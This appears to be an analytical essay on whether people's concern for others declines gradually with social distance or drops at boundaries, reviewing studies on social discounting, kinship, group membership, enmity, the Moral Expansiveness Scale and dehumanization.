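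The family effect can also make the average curve look smoother than individual curves. More than 90% of students in each country named a relative as number 1, over 70% as number 2, over half as number 3 and over 40% as number 5. By number 10, only about 20% of the Chinese students did. Suppose everyone gave 70% to relatives and 40% to everyone else, however close they were within each group. Taking those percentages as exact, the averages at distances 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 would be 67%, 61%, 55%, 52% and 46%. These averages would resemble a discount curve solely because the share of relatives falls with distance.

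This can't be the whole explanation, because the actual Chinese averages fell much further, from 84% to 43%, and Liu and colleagues found that distance still mattered when they took family into account. But some of the smoothness in the group curve may come from mixing two kinds of recipient.

### Social distance is only a rank

The shape of any of these curves depends on treating N as a real distance, when it is only a position on a list. The difference in closeness between numbers 1 and 2 may be far greater than between numbers 71 and 72, even though each pair is one place apart.

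Suppose the felt distance to person number N is (aN)ᵇ. The constant-sensitivity curve is then a plain exponential in felt distance for every value of b, so someone with a = 0.05 and b = 8 no longer has a step. That person's felt distance is 0.004 to number 10 and 256 to number 40, and their generosity declines smoothly between the two. Stegall and colleagues similarly interpret the exponent s as a distortion in how people perceive social distance.

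In *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults*, Forbes, Hughes and colleagues (2025) asked 37 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults to divide money with people at six social distances. They summarized each person's choices at each distance as an angle. At 45 degrees, the other person gets as much as the chooser on average, and a lower angle means the other person gets less. The averages for the non-autistic group were as follows:

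| Social distance | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angle (degrees) | 40 | 31 | 27 | 21 | 8 | 6 |

Most of the fall comes early when plotted against N, with 14 degrees lost by number 10 and only 2 between numbers 50 and 100. But Forbes and colleagues renumbered the six distances from 1 to 6 and fitted a straight line, which fell by 7 degrees per step (5 in the autistic group, who were more generous to distant people). On that scale the steep early fall disappears, and one of the largest drops is between numbers 20 and 50, where the recipient also changes from a particular person to someone whose name the participant can't remember.

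Using ratings of closeness instead of ranks would help a little, because people at the same position on two lists may not feel equally close. Before their experiment, Liu and colleagues asked students to rate how distant various people felt on a 100-point scale. The Chinese students put acquaintances at 36 on average and strangers at 82, while the French students put them at 60 and 98. But we don't know whether the gap between 10 and 20 on such a scale equals the gap between 80 and 90, so ratings leave the shape of the curve uncertain too.

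Stretching the social distance scale changes the spacing between people but not the amount each one receives. If someone gives $75 to each of five people and nothing to five others, no spacing of those ten people will produce a gift of $40. Gaps between clusters of amounts, and exact zeros, are therefore better evidence of a boundary than the shape of a curve.

Even a cluster can mislead if the researcher asks about too few people on the list. A participant who gives number 20 half the money and number 50 nothing might give number 35 a quarter, so the researcher would have to ask about more people between 20 and 50. If the drop always falls between two neighbours on the list, and the participant says they feel about equally close to both, a smooth decline in concern as closeness decreases can't easily explain it.

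### What individual answers show so far

Few researchers report the patterns of individual answers. In the drug trial *Enhancement in dopamine reduces generous behaviour in women*, researchers fitted a hyperbola to each participant's answers but assessed the fit only for the group. Sharp, Barr and colleagues (2011) studied boys and found that social discounting described their behaviour well, though some had atypical patterns of answers, which were more common before adolescence.

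Forbes and colleagues come closer to what is needed. To check that the autistic participants weren't just repeating the same answer, they counted how many different angles each person produced over the six distances. The average was 4.5 in the autistic group and 4.7 in the non-autistic group, and three people in each group had the same angle at all six distances. A person with exactly two levels of generosity would have produced two angles. This is evidence against perfectly flat steps, but each angle combines answers to six questions, so a small change in one answer can alter it. Someone with angles of 35, 34, 35, 33, 5 and 6 degrees would count as having five different values despite an obvious drop.

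*Common thought patterns reflect generosity, fairness, and social context* reports two peaks in how often the 320 participants in a game made the generous choice. Averages over such a group would hide two types of person. But the game didn't vary social distance, so it doesn't show whether anyone treats close and distant people in two distinct ways.

Amormino, Graue and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the Social Discounting Task*, cut the usual 63 choices to seven items and tested the short form on 993 people in two studies. Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.67 and 0.69, and generosity again fell along a hyperbola. The correlations suggest that the short form ranks people in roughly the same order as the long one. Neither result shows that each person's generosity declines smoothly, because someone whose generosity falls gradually can have the same estimated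 k as someone whose generosity drops suddenly.

In *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025) gave the full 63 choices to 715 people, 288 of whom had very high psychopathy scores. A hyperbola fitted the combined data far better than an exponential curve or a straight line, with an AIC of about 46,143, against 49,022 for the exponential and 48,270 for the line. They also estimated k for each person and found that it was higher in the high-psychopathy group. But they did not compare the hyperbola with a step function.

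None of these studies establishes whether an individual's concern for others declines gradually or drops suddenly. Nero and colleagues have made their raw data public, so other researchers could look for sudden drops in each participant's seven amounts. True zeros would be harder to find, because the smallest sacrifice the task offered was giving up $10 so the other person would get $75, which is again too large to distinguish slight concern from none.

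## Whether kinship, group membership and enmity add steps to the curve

Questions with smaller stakes could separate slight concern from none, but they wouldn't show how people treat their enemies if no enemies are on the list. Some versions of the task exclude them. In *Gender-Specific Effects of Cognitive Load on Social Discounting* (2016), Strombach, Margittai and colleagues asked people in Düsseldorf to name someone at each of six social distances, but told them not to include anybody they had negative feelings about.

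The rule makes sense if the aim is to isolate the effect of distance, because a hated brother-in-law at number 20 would put a dip in the curve that doesn't reflect how people usually treat someone at that distance. But it also leaves out of the study the people most likely to be excluded from moral concern.

The choices would have hidden the degree of hostility anyway. Participants chose between €75 for both people and a sum from €75 to €165 for themselves alone. The most hostile choice was to take €75 alone when the other person could also have had €75 at no cost to the participant. Participants who found the recipient mildly annoying could make that choice, as could those who would have paid €50 to harm them.

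### Relatives at the same distance

Researchers can compare relatives with friends at equal closeness, because most people's lists include both. Curry, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Altruism in social networks*, asked 111 people how willing they would be to help 12 relatives and friends, and how emotionally close they felt to each. Participants were more willing to help relatives than equally close friends, a difference called the kinship premium. They only reported what they would do, but Liu and colleagues found a similar premium with real money.

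Part of any such kinship premium may come from error in measuring closeness. Suppose true closeness averages 80 on a 100-point scale for relatives and 60 for friends, and that within each group 80% of the variation in ratings is real and the rest is noise. If a relative and a friend are both rated 70, the relative's rating is probably a little too low, because it is below the average for relatives, and the best guess at the true figure is 72. The friend's rating is probably a little too high, and the best guess is 68. By these estimates the relative is closer, and would get more help even if kinship itself made no difference.

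Noise alone is unlikely to produce the whole effect. If each point of closeness were worth 1% of the money, the premium in the example would be 4%, but Liu and colleagues found about 12%. For noise to produce a 12% premium, only 40% of the variation in ratings could be real, and the rest would have to be noise. People probably judge their closeness to their own friends more accurately than that.

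Kinship seems to add a mild step. Non-relatives get less than relatives but still get a good deal, and nobody is excluded entirely. Liu and colleagues found that the premium for relatives shrank with social distance, as it would if kinship multiplied the weight a person gets rather than adding a fixed bonus. If kinship raised every weight by a quarter, for example, a relative would get 0.80 where a friend got 0.64, and further out 0.40 where a friend got 0.32, so the gap would halve. This is weak evidence that the mind multiplies cues together, which would allow a zero on one cue to exclude someone completely.

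### Strangers in an invented group

Researchers can separate group membership from personal closeness by assigning strangers to new groups. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015) did this in three experiments in *Minding the Gap*. Participants felt more empathy for members of their own group than for members of a competing one. This gap shrank when they read short descriptions of individuals, especially of what those people were thinking and feeling. The descriptions seem to have worked by making it harder for participants to notice which group someone belonged to.

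The two-part view predicts something like this, since the weight people give someone should return to its ordinary level once the category stops applying. But the gradual view predicts it too, because group membership could be one cue among many, and a cue that people don't notice can't lower the weight they give anyone.

Group membership also affects what people do, though not by much on average. In a meta-analysis of cooperation experiments, Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) found that people cooperated more with their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). If cooperation is normally distributed, a randomly chosen decision about an insider will be more cooperative than one about an outsider 59% of the time, compared with 50% if groups made no difference. Balliet and colleagues attribute the difference to favouring insiders rather than disparaging outsiders, as Binder,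 Schultze and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Self-Reported Helping, Punishment, and Moral Courage Within and Across Group Boundaries*.

### Donations to Italians, Ukrainians and Africans

Experiments with only two groups can't distinguish a step from a slope, because any two points fit both. If an experiment includes two out-groups at different distances, the further one should get less than the nearer one if concern falls with distance, but both should get the same if people only distinguish "us" from "them".

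Cattaneo, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Out-group penalties in refugee assistance*, gave 4,087 Italians one euro each and let them donate any part of it. They randomly assigned the donations to Italian victims of violence, refugees from Ukraine or refugees from African countries at war. Donors also chose how much of their gift the charity should hand over in cash instead of goods. In the table, the figures for each refugee group are the averages for Italian recipients minus the estimated differences.

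| Recipients | Average donation (cents) | Share in cash, among donors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italians | 54.5 | 26.1% |
| Ukrainians | 46.6 | 25.6% |
| Africans | 46.4 | 21.6% |

Donations were about 8 cents lower for refugees than for Italians, but did not clearly differ between the two sets of refugees. The reported p-value of 0.913 for the second comparison implies a margin of error of about 3 cents, so a second drop of 8 cents is very unlikely. The share of people who gave nothing was also higher for refugees than for Italians, but about the same for both sets of refugees.

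This is some of the better evidence for a step at a group boundary, but refugees still received 85% of what Italians did, so the step is far from exclusion. Each respondent also saw only one group. People asked to give to both Ukrainians and Africans might have given more to one group than the other, though Cattaneo and colleagues avoided this design because some people would have felt pressure to split the money equally.

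African refugees did receive a smaller cash share than Ukrainian refugees. Cattaneo and colleagues take reluctance to give cash as a sign of prejudice, because donors who refused to give it were more likely to predict that recipients would spend it on things like alcohol or drugs. If so, distance may affect trust without affecting generosity. But the difference between respondents' predictions for Ukrainians and Africans was small and not statistically significant, so this mistrust may not explain why Africans got less cash.

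Left-leaning respondents treated all three groups alike, while right-leaning respondents penalized Africans more than Ukrainians, in both the amount and the cash share. The two-level average therefore doesn't describe right-leaning respondents, who were the most inclined to favour Italians and seem to have discriminated by degree.

### Two out-groups in Shanghai

Antinyan, Aydinyan and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of In-Group Favoritism and Out-Group Discrimination*, found much the same thing in China, in enough detail to show how it comes about. The participants were Han Chinese with household registration in Shanghai. Each divided money among another Han person registered in Shanghai, a Han migrant from a nearby rural area, and a Uyghur migrant from the far west of the country. The division didn't affect the participant's own pay.

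Participants dividing a gain of 30 yuan felt closer to the Han migrant than to the Uyghur migrant but gave both almost the same amount. Antinyan and colleagues conclude that people simply divided others into in-group and out-group. The table groups participants into types by how they divided the money and gives the averages for each type. Six participants who fit none of the types are included only in the overall average.

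| | Shanghai Han | Han migrant | Uyghur migrant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt distance (1 to 4) | 1.63 | 2.48 | 3.02 |
| Average received (yuan) | 11.01 | 9.53 | 9.46 |
| From the 58 who split equally | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| From the 29 who favoured the in-group | 15.17 | 8.31 | 6.52 |
| From the 11 who favoured both out-groups | 5.27 | 9.55 | 15.18 |

Hardly anyone behaved like the average. The 29 people who favoured their own group gave the more distant migrant less than the nearer one. The 11 who favoured outsiders gave the more distant migrant more, perhaps because Uyghur migrants are generally worse off, and their large gifts cancelled out the downward slope in the average. Averaging seems to have turned individual slopes into a step here, whereas in the earlier example of ten givers it turned individual steps into a smooth curve. With only 29 people, though, the difference between 8.31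 and 6.52 could be due to chance.

The equal splits are hard to interpret as welfare weights. Someone who added up weighted gains would give the maximum, 20 yuan, to whoever mattered most to them. Giving everyone 10 suggests a rule of fairness that covers all three recipients. Under Opotow's definition of moral exclusion, such rules don't apply to an excluded person, so by that test more than half of the participants had excluded nobody.

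Other participants divided a loss of 30 yuan, after each recipient had been given 20. The recipients ended up with 10.17, 9.81 and 10.02 yuan, and the in-group advantage was no longer significant. People who favoured their own group did so just as strongly as with gains. The change came mainly from people who favoured outsiders, who gave the Han migrant more when dividing losses. Since the boundary appeared in the averages for gains but not for losses, it probably isn't a fixed feature of how people see each other.

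### Helping in a hostile country

None of those recipients was an enemy. Binder and colleagues tried to include one by asking 522 people in Germany to imagine a work project in their home region, in an unfamiliar part of Germany or in a foreign country that was openly hostile to Germans. Participants rated how likely they were to help in situations there, such as when a lost child was looking for its parents or a woman had fallen onto railway tracks.

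Reported willingness to help was about 5 points lower (out of 100) in the unfamiliar region than at home, and 4 points lower in the hostile country. Neither difference was significant, but the estimates are imprecise enough that the true drop could be about 10 points, so hostility may still add a step. Nearly a quarter of the helping answers were at the top of the scale, which could also hide a difference. Someone who says he is 100% likely to save a woman from a train at home can't give a higher answer to show that he cares more about people there.

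Participants rated closeness by choosing among seven pictures of two circles, with higher numbers for more overlap. The averages were 4.0 for the home region, 2.7 for the unfamiliar one and 2.4 for the hostile country. Many people had already given unfamiliar Germans the lowest scores, so they had little room to rate a hostile country any lower. Binder and colleagues added two more distant pictures in a second study of 440 people, but participants still did not rate the hostile country as significantly more distant than the unfamiliar region.

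The comparison with the hostile country was also not properly randomized in either study. In the first, Binder and colleagues added the hostile country a year after collecting the other answers. In the second, a coding error sent the first 332 people to the two German regions only, and everyone who enrolled after that got the hostile country. These flaws in randomization may explain the strangest result, that people in the second study said they were more likely to rescue the woman from the tracks in the hostile country than at home (p = 0.042). The difference was no longer significant after adjusting for changes in felt closeness.

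The questions were also more about places than people. Most participants probably didn't think of a lost child in a hostile country as an enemy. The setting had more effect on answers to questions about moral courage, such as objecting to an immoral plan by the company's leaders. Compared with at home, participants in the first study were 8 points less likely to speak up in the unfamiliar region and 9 points less likely in the hostile country, so crossing the national boundary added almost nothing to the drop from leaving home.

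### Outsiders and the rival side in a war

Refugees from a civil war have had real enemies. In *War exposure, altruism, and the recalibration of welfare tradeoffs*, Hall, Kahn and colleagues (2021) gave 1,521 refugees from Syria and Iraq a task that measures welfare weights, and varied the group, sex and age of the other person. Participants were less generous to members of other groups than to members of their own, to men than to women, and to the young than to the old. Hall and colleagues link all three differences to threat, since participants saw outsiders, men and young people as more dangerous.

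A group boundary can't explain why a young man gets less than an old woman from the same group. The result fits the theory of welfare trade-off ratios better, because being an outsider and being a young man can both lower the same ratio. Hall and colleagues also found that exposure to war increased the bias against threatening categories of people.

Other studies of war suggest that concern for insiders and concern for outsiders can change separately. Bauer, Cassar and colleagues (2014), in *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases*, tested more than 1,000 children and adults in Georgia and Sierra Leone. People who had experienced more of the war between about ages 7 and 20 were more egalitarian toward their own group, but not toward others. Kibris, Pickard and Uler, in *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*,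 found instead that exposure to conflict lowered donations to the out-group and left donations to the in-group unchanged in an experiment with real money.

A single discount rate doesn't easily explain either result. A stranger from one's own group and a stranger from another group are presumably about equally far down one's list of acquaintances, so a steeper curve should reduce donations to both. Belonging to another group could be counted as a kind of distance, but if "distance" covers whatever lowers generosity, the claim that generosity falls with distance can't be wrong.

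Whether outsiders are linked to the other side in a conflict also seems to matter. EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with researchers who study refugee hosting, reports that in eastern Liberia, people who had survived violence were less likely to discriminate against outsiders when asked whom they would take in. They also hosted many more refugees, including Muslims, who are a religious out-group there. In Syria, by contrast, Sunni Muslims who had experienced violence were less willing than other Sunnis to host displaced Christians, according to a study summarized in the Joint Data Center's *Violence, Displacement, and Support for Internally Displaced Persons*. The study attributes this to resentment of Assyrian Christians for supporting the Assad regime.

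Both groups of hosts were judging people of another religion, so religious distance alone doesn't explain the difference. The Syrian hosts seem to have been reacting to the side the Christians had taken. Similarly, a hypothesis that Binder and colleagues take from Klein and Bastian (2023) holds that people with a strong bond to their own group cooperate well with outsiders until the outsiders pose a threat.

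### Too much empathy for one's own side

People may also accept harm to outsiders without wishing them any. Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017), in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, studied how Americans regarded Arabs, Hungarians regarded refugees and Greeks regarded Germans. They expected that the gap between empathy for one's own group and empathy for the other group would predict people's attitudes better than how empathetic they were in general. (Passive harm is harm done by withholding help, as opposed to attacking someone.)

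The results supported this in all three settings. Empathy for the in-group and empathy for the out-group had independent and opposite effects. Among people with equal empathy for the out-group, those with more empathy for the in-group were less inclined to help the out-group.

Loving my neighbours more shouldn't lower the welfare weight I give refugees, but it can change which policies I support, because many political choices set one group's interests against another's. Suppose two Hungarians each give refugees a weight of 0.2, but one gives fellow Hungarians 0.3 and the other gives them 0.8. A policy would bring refugees $300 in benefits and cost Hungarians $100. Both value the benefit to refugees at $60. The first values the cost at $30 and supports the policy, while the second values it at $80 and opposes it.

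The second Hungarian gives refugees exactly the same weight as her neighbour does, but someone who saw only her vote might conclude that she gave them no weight or wished them ill. Opposition to helping a group is therefore poor evidence of exclusion unless the researcher also knows how large a burden the person thinks the help would impose, and on whom.

### Paying to make others worse off

Only a negative weight on another person's welfare can explain why someone would pay to make that person worse off when nobody gains from it. Qi and colleagues found that people gave negative weights to personal adversaries, but the payoffs in their study were hypothetical.

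Zizzo and Oswald tested this with real money in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). Participants, who were strangers to each other and belonged to no rival groups, could give up some of their own money to destroy some of the other players' money, and most did. The richer players lost more, which suggests that envy or a sense of unfairness was a motive. A stranger who would get a modest positive weight in a discounting task may get a negative one after winning more money than the person choosing.

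Group membership gives people another reason to harm strangers. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) discusses the hypothesis, which goes back to Darwin, that kindness within groups and aggression between them evolved together. The two motives, known as "in-group love" and "out-group hate", are hard to tell apart in an ordinary conflict, because a soldier who attacks the enemy is also defending his own side.

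De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden (2015), in *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals*, used a game that can distinguish whether people give a rival group negative, zero or positive weight. Players can keep their money or pay into either of two pools. Both pools benefit the player's own group by the same amount, but one also takes money from the rival group. A player who gives the rivals a negative weight, however small, should choose the harmful pool, one who gives them a small positive weight should choose the harmless pool, and one who gives them no weight has no reason to prefer either.

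This is a more sensitive test than most of those above, because it can distinguish slight concern from none without offering anybody thousands of dollars. When Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv introduced the game in 2008, players put almost all their contributions into the harmless pool. Most of them therefore either had some concern for the rivals or followed a rule against hurting people for no reason, which cost them nothing. But the rivals were members of a laboratory group, and people who had fought a war against each other might well choose differently.

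Hostility in this game also depends on the player's state of mind. De Dreu and colleagues had 95 people play it, after mentally taxing some of them to make their impulses harder to control. Parochial altruism, meaning help for one's own group combined with neglect or harm of its rivals, appeared especially among the taxed players. A person may therefore give a rival less weight after a tiring day.

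### Whether enmity lies beyond indifference

Welfare weights can be negative, but social distance cannot account for negative weights because the hyperbola stays above zero at every distance. Enemies are also often people someone knows very well, such as former husbands, brothers and business partners.

Binder and colleagues point out that their circles cannot represent hatred, since moving two circles further apart only shows that someone is more of a stranger. They suggest drawing a barrier between the circles, and ask whether love of one's own group and hatred of another are distinct phenomena that no single scale can capture.

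So enmity needs its own term. This term might subtract a fixed amount from the weight a person would otherwise have, or it might reverse the sign of that weight, so that hostility is strongest where concern would have been strongest. The table shows both versions for k = 0.05, with 0.5 as the amount subtracted.

| Social distance before the quarrel | Weight without enmity | Enmity subtracts 0.5 | Enmity reverses the sign |
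| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.80 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 100 | 0.17 | −0.33 | −0.17 |

If enmity subtracts from concern, people should still help a close friend who has wronged them and be hostile only to distant people who have done the same. Hostility would then be on the same scale as concern, reached when the cues add up to less than zero. If enmity instead reverses the sign of concern, people should treat the close friend worst of all. Hostility would then be a different state from indifference, because people would go from strong concern to strong hostility without being indifferent in between.

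Some parents go on paying the debts of sons who have robbed them, and some divorcing couples spend heavily on lawyers to stop each other from getting the house. Qi and colleagues' data can't settle whether enmity adds a step to the curve, because participants ranked people by how close they felt at the time, and an adversary's rank may already reflect the quarrel. In a better test, participants would report how close they were to each adversary before the quarrel, then have chances to pay to benefit that person and to impose a loss on them.

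## Whether those outside the moral circle get no concern or a little

Few people have a murderer or a terrorist among the 100 people closest to them, so social discounting tasks reveal little about how much concern such people get. Researchers who study the moral circle instead name a kind of person and ask participants how much moral concern that person deserves. Participants give up nothing when they make these judgments, and the judgments may not match what they would do, but they cover the people whom others are most likely to exclude.

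### Thirty entities in four zones

In *Moral Expansiveness* (2016), Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues introduced the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Participants place each of 30 entities in one of four zones.

| Zone | What the participant thinks the entity deserves | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner circle | The highest concern, with a personal obligation to ensure its welfare | 3 |
| Outer circle | Moderate concern, with a much weaker obligation | 2 |
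| Fringes | Minimal concern, with no obligation | 1 |
| Outside | No concern | 0 |

The scale has ten categories of three entities each, so a category can score from 0 to 9 and the whole scale from 0 to 90.

In earlier studies, such as Laham's, participants only marked who was in the moral circle and who was out. Crimston and colleagues objected that this hides a large difference. One person may think a refugee's needs come before almost everything else, while another thinks they deserve only limited consideration, and both would put the refugee in the circle. The researchers also wanted participants to think about obligations, because granting somebody moral standing means more if one accepts some sacrifice on their behalf.

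The four zones don't show that concern comes in degrees, because the researchers built the degrees into the answer options. Someone with a sharp boundary and several levels of concern inside it could easily fill in the form.

The table gives the average scores of 117 Americans in the first study.

| Category | Entities | Average score (0 to 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family and friends | Parent, partner, friend | 8.90 |
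| In-group | Fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 6.40 |
| Revered people | President, soldier, charity worker | 5.39 |
| Stigmatized people | Refugee, gay person, mentally disabled person | 5.35 |
| Out-group | Foreigner, political opponent, person of another religion | 4.52 |
| More sentient animals | Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
| Environment | Coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon | 3.53 |
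| Less sentient animals | Chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Plants | Redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
| Villains | Murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 |

The out-group score averages 1.5 points per entity, halfway between the fringes and the outer circle. Ordinary outsiders got less concern than insiders, but on average they were far from excluded.

Participants mostly placed villains outside the boundary. Villains averaged 0.37 points each, and every placement in one of the three inner zones earned at least one point, so at most 37% of placements were inside the boundary and at least 63% were outside. But at least a quarter of participants kept at least one villain inside. If fewer had, they would have had to give villains more points to produce the same average, and the scores would have varied more than they did (the standard deviation was 1.77).

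The true average may be slightly higher, because the researchers dropped participants who scored villains above family or the in-group, assuming those participants weren't taking the task seriously.

Villains also scored lower than plants, and it is hard to believe that this is because people feel closer to rose bushes.

### Whether the lowest zone means zero

Taken literally, the lowest zone means no concern at all. Its description calls concern for the entities in it "extreme or nonsensical", and anyone who feels a little concern for a murderer can put him in the fringes instead.

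But participants may not take the description of the last zone literally. They are sorting 30 things relative to each other, and someone who has already put a bee in the fringes may feel that a murderer belongs lower. The last zone is the only one lower, so she may put him there even though she might still call an ambulance for him.

The scores also can't go below zero. A participant who is indifferent to a terrorist and one who would pay to see him suffer both give him 0, so this zone can contain small positive, zero and negative weights. As in the game with two pools, a choice in which the participant gives up nothing could distinguish them, such as whether to press a button that spares the terrorist an hour of toothache.

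Crimston and colleagues ask whether villains score so low because participants doubt that villains can suffer or because participants think villains deserve punishment. The second explanation seems much more likely, since hardly anyone doubts that a terrorist feels pain. If so, many participants exclude villains only in the second of the two senses that Olson and colleagues distinguish. They think harsh treatment is justified, but many of them would presumably still want the terrorist to have a trial.

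People's moral boundaries also shift for reasons that have little to do with the entity being judged. In their later review, Crimston and colleagues report that people are less likely to include animals when they are about to eat meat. In another study in the review, people who had to think of three entities worthy of inclusion ended up with larger circles than people who had the harder task of thinking of 15. Excluding an animal therefore probably doesn't always reflect a settled view that it counts for nothing.

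### What people say they would sacrifice

If the scale measures concern, people with higher scores should be willing to give up more. Crimston and colleagues tested this with several kinds of sacrifice, including donating a kidney to people such as a refugee or a convicted murderer. Total scores correlated at 0.25 with willingness to donate, averaged over seven recipients.

The most extreme test resembles the trade-offs discussed earlier, because larger numbers could make up for low concern. In this study, 289 Americans imagined that a dictator was about to wipe out a group but would spare it if one volunteer died in its place. They said how many members of the group would have to be at risk before they would volunteer. The answers ranged from "1–10" to the entire group, followed by "never". The eight groups included people from the participant's home town, people from Africa, prisoners,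 chimpanzees and ants.

People who scored higher on the scale were somewhat more willing to die. The correlation was 0.25 across all eight groups and 0.20 for prisoners, so the scale accounted for about 6% and 4% of the differences in people's willingness. After adjustment for 17 other measures, including empathy and religiosity, the scale explained a further 2% of the differences in overall willingness.

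Someone who answers "never" may still give the group some weight. Suppose a man refuses to die even to save everyone in Africa, more than a billion people. By the usual formula, he gives each of them less than a billionth of the weight he gives himself. If he values his own life at $10 million, he should value each of theirs at less than a cent. Yet he may well give $20 to a famine appeal. He is unwilling to die, so a researcher who wants to measure his concern has to ask for a smaller sacrifice.

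The answers aren't comparable between groups either, because the options switch from numbers to percentages after "100–1,000". In a town of 5,000 people, the next option, 10%, means 500 people, which is already within the previous range, but for ants, 10% is an enormous number.

In the final study, Crimston and colleagues measured behaviour by giving 89 Australian students the chance to write a letter supporting legal personhood for a chimpanzee named Tommy. The odds of writing were about 6% higher for each extra point on the scale, or about 80% higher for ten extra points. The estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval only just excludes no effect.

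These results all use total scores, so they show that people with wider circles sacrifice more, but not whether willingness to sacrifice drops unusually sharply at the boundary. The researchers' own data could help test this, because chimpanzees, redwoods and coral reefs appear both on the scale and in the dictator study. If the lowest zone is a separate category, willingness to sacrifice for a chimpanzee should fall more when its placement changes from the fringes to outside than when it changes from the outer circle to the fringes.

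### Responsibility for what

Whether people include someone in the moral circle may also depend on what they think they would owe that person. Sunar, Cesur and colleagues (2026) study this in *How Does Type of Moral Responsibility Affect the Extent of the Moral Circle?*, using a theory that divides social relationships into four kinds. In communal sharing, people look after each other. In authority ranking, some guide and others obey. In equality matching, everyone gets the same, and in market pricing, people get shares in proportion to something, such as what they put in.

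*Moral Circle Depends on Relational Model* (2023), which seems to come from the same project, summarizes results from about 600 students in Turkey, the United States and the Czech Republic. The students rated their responsibility toward 35 targets from 0 (none at all) to 6. The researchers varied whether responsibility meant taking care of the target, guiding it, obeying it, sharing equally with it or giving it a proportional share.

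Students gave higher ratings to targets they didn't feel close to when the question was about sharing equally than when it was about care, guidance or obedience. Their ratings for equal and proportional sharing didn't clearly differ. The effect was small, since the kind of responsibility explained less than 4% of the variation in these ratings, but it makes sense. I can think I have no duty to look after a burglar and still think he should get the same portion of food as the other prisoners.

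Opotow defines moral exclusion partly by whether fairness applies to someone, whereas the inner zone of the Moral Expansiveness Scale concerns ensuring their welfare. A study that measures only care will probably find more exclusion than one that measures fairness. This difference also complicates the two-part view, which may need separate boundaries for fairness and care.

### Brain responses to homeless people and drug addicts

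People may not admit that they see others as less than human, so some researchers have looked for signs of it in the brain. In *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, Harris and Fiske (2006) showed ten Princeton undergraduates 48 photographs of people from eight social groups. The students lay in a scanner and chose which of four emotions each picture made them feel.

The study builds on the theory that people judge groups by warmth (whether the group means well) and competence. Groups that seem both warm and competent, such as Olympic athletes, inspire pride. Rich people seem competent but cold and inspire envy, while elderly people seem warm but incompetent and inspire pity. Homeless people and drug addicts seem to lack both qualities and inspire disgust.

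Harris and Fiske studied the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is reliably more active when people think about other people than about objects. It responded significantly to pictures of groups that inspired pride, envy and pity, but not to pictures of homeless people and drug addicts. Those pictures instead activated the insula and amygdala, a pattern the researchers describe as consistent with disgust. They concluded that people may perceive such groups as less than human.

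A response that isn't statistically significant may still be above zero, so this result is weaker evidence for a boundary than it looks. Harris and Fiske also report how strongly each kind of group activated the part of this area that responded to all three of the other emotions.

| Emotion | Groups | t value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Envy | Rich people, business professionals | 4.27 |
| Pride | Middle-class Americans, Olympic athletes | 3.96 |
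| Pity | Elderly people, disabled people | 3.55 |
| Disgust | Homeless people, drug addicts | 2.79 |

A higher t value means a clearer response. With ten participants, it has to exceed 3.25 to pass the 1% threshold that the researchers used. The response to homeless people and drug addicts fell short but would have passed the more common 5% threshold, which requires a t value above 2.26. So the area seems to have responded to them, but more weakly. Even that difference may be exaggerated, because choosing an area for its response to the other three kinds of group biases the comparison against the fourth.

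Harris and Fiske also showed pictures of objects to 12 other students. The same area responded slightly to objects that inspired envy, such as a stack of money. The researchers suggest that these students were thinking about the money's owner. That is plausible, but it means that activity in this area doesn't by itself show that someone is looking at a human being.

Later work has not settled which brain responses go with dehumanization. *Seeing human* reports a study that used images and stories likening people to animals or machines, or contrasting people with them. The results conflicted with earlier brain research, so the researchers ran a second study to investigate the discrepancy.

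Even if the area had not responded at all, we wouldn't know how much the students cared about homeless people, because nobody asked them to help one. Many people give money to homeless people while trying not to think about them.

### Less human or just less liked

Other researchers ask about dehumanization directly. On the Ascent of Man scale, which Kteily and colleagues introduced in 2015, participants see the familiar picture of an ape-like ancestor turning by stages into an upright human, then rate how "evolved and civilized" a group is from 0 to 100.

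People who dislike a group may give it a low rating simply to be rude. Bruneau, Kteily and Laustsen (2017), in *The Unique Effects of Blatant Dehumanization on Attitudes and Behavior*, note that these ratings typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6 with ratings of how warmly people feel toward the group. The two ratings therefore share between a quarter and about a third of their variation, so they may measure different things.

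The researchers surveyed 3,792 people in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Spain and Greece during the refugee crisis that began in 2015. People who rated Muslim refugees as less evolved were more hostile to them in attitudes and behaviour, even after adjusting for political ideology, dislike and general empathy. Participants felt warmest toward their own group but rated several high-status foreign groups at least as evolved as themselves.

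That last result separates dehumanization from dislike, but people presumably don't think richer foreigners are more human than themselves. Some may have rated groups on technology, wealth or government instead, in which case a rating of 70 for refugees is weak evidence of whether they think refugees count morally.

Brain scans also suggest that dehumanization is more than dislike. In *Denying Humanity* (2018), Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues had participants judge ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats, on four scales. Activity in two regions on the left side of the brain varied with how much participants dehumanized a group, while activity in a different region varied with how much they liked it. One of the two left-side regions responded strongly to animals and low-status human groups, and less to high-status ones.

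So there may be two processes, as the two-part view holds, but this isn't evidence that either is a gate. Activity in these regions went up and down with the ratings, as it would if the process were gradual. A sudden jump at some level of dehumanization could also produce this correlation, so the result doesn't rule out a gate.

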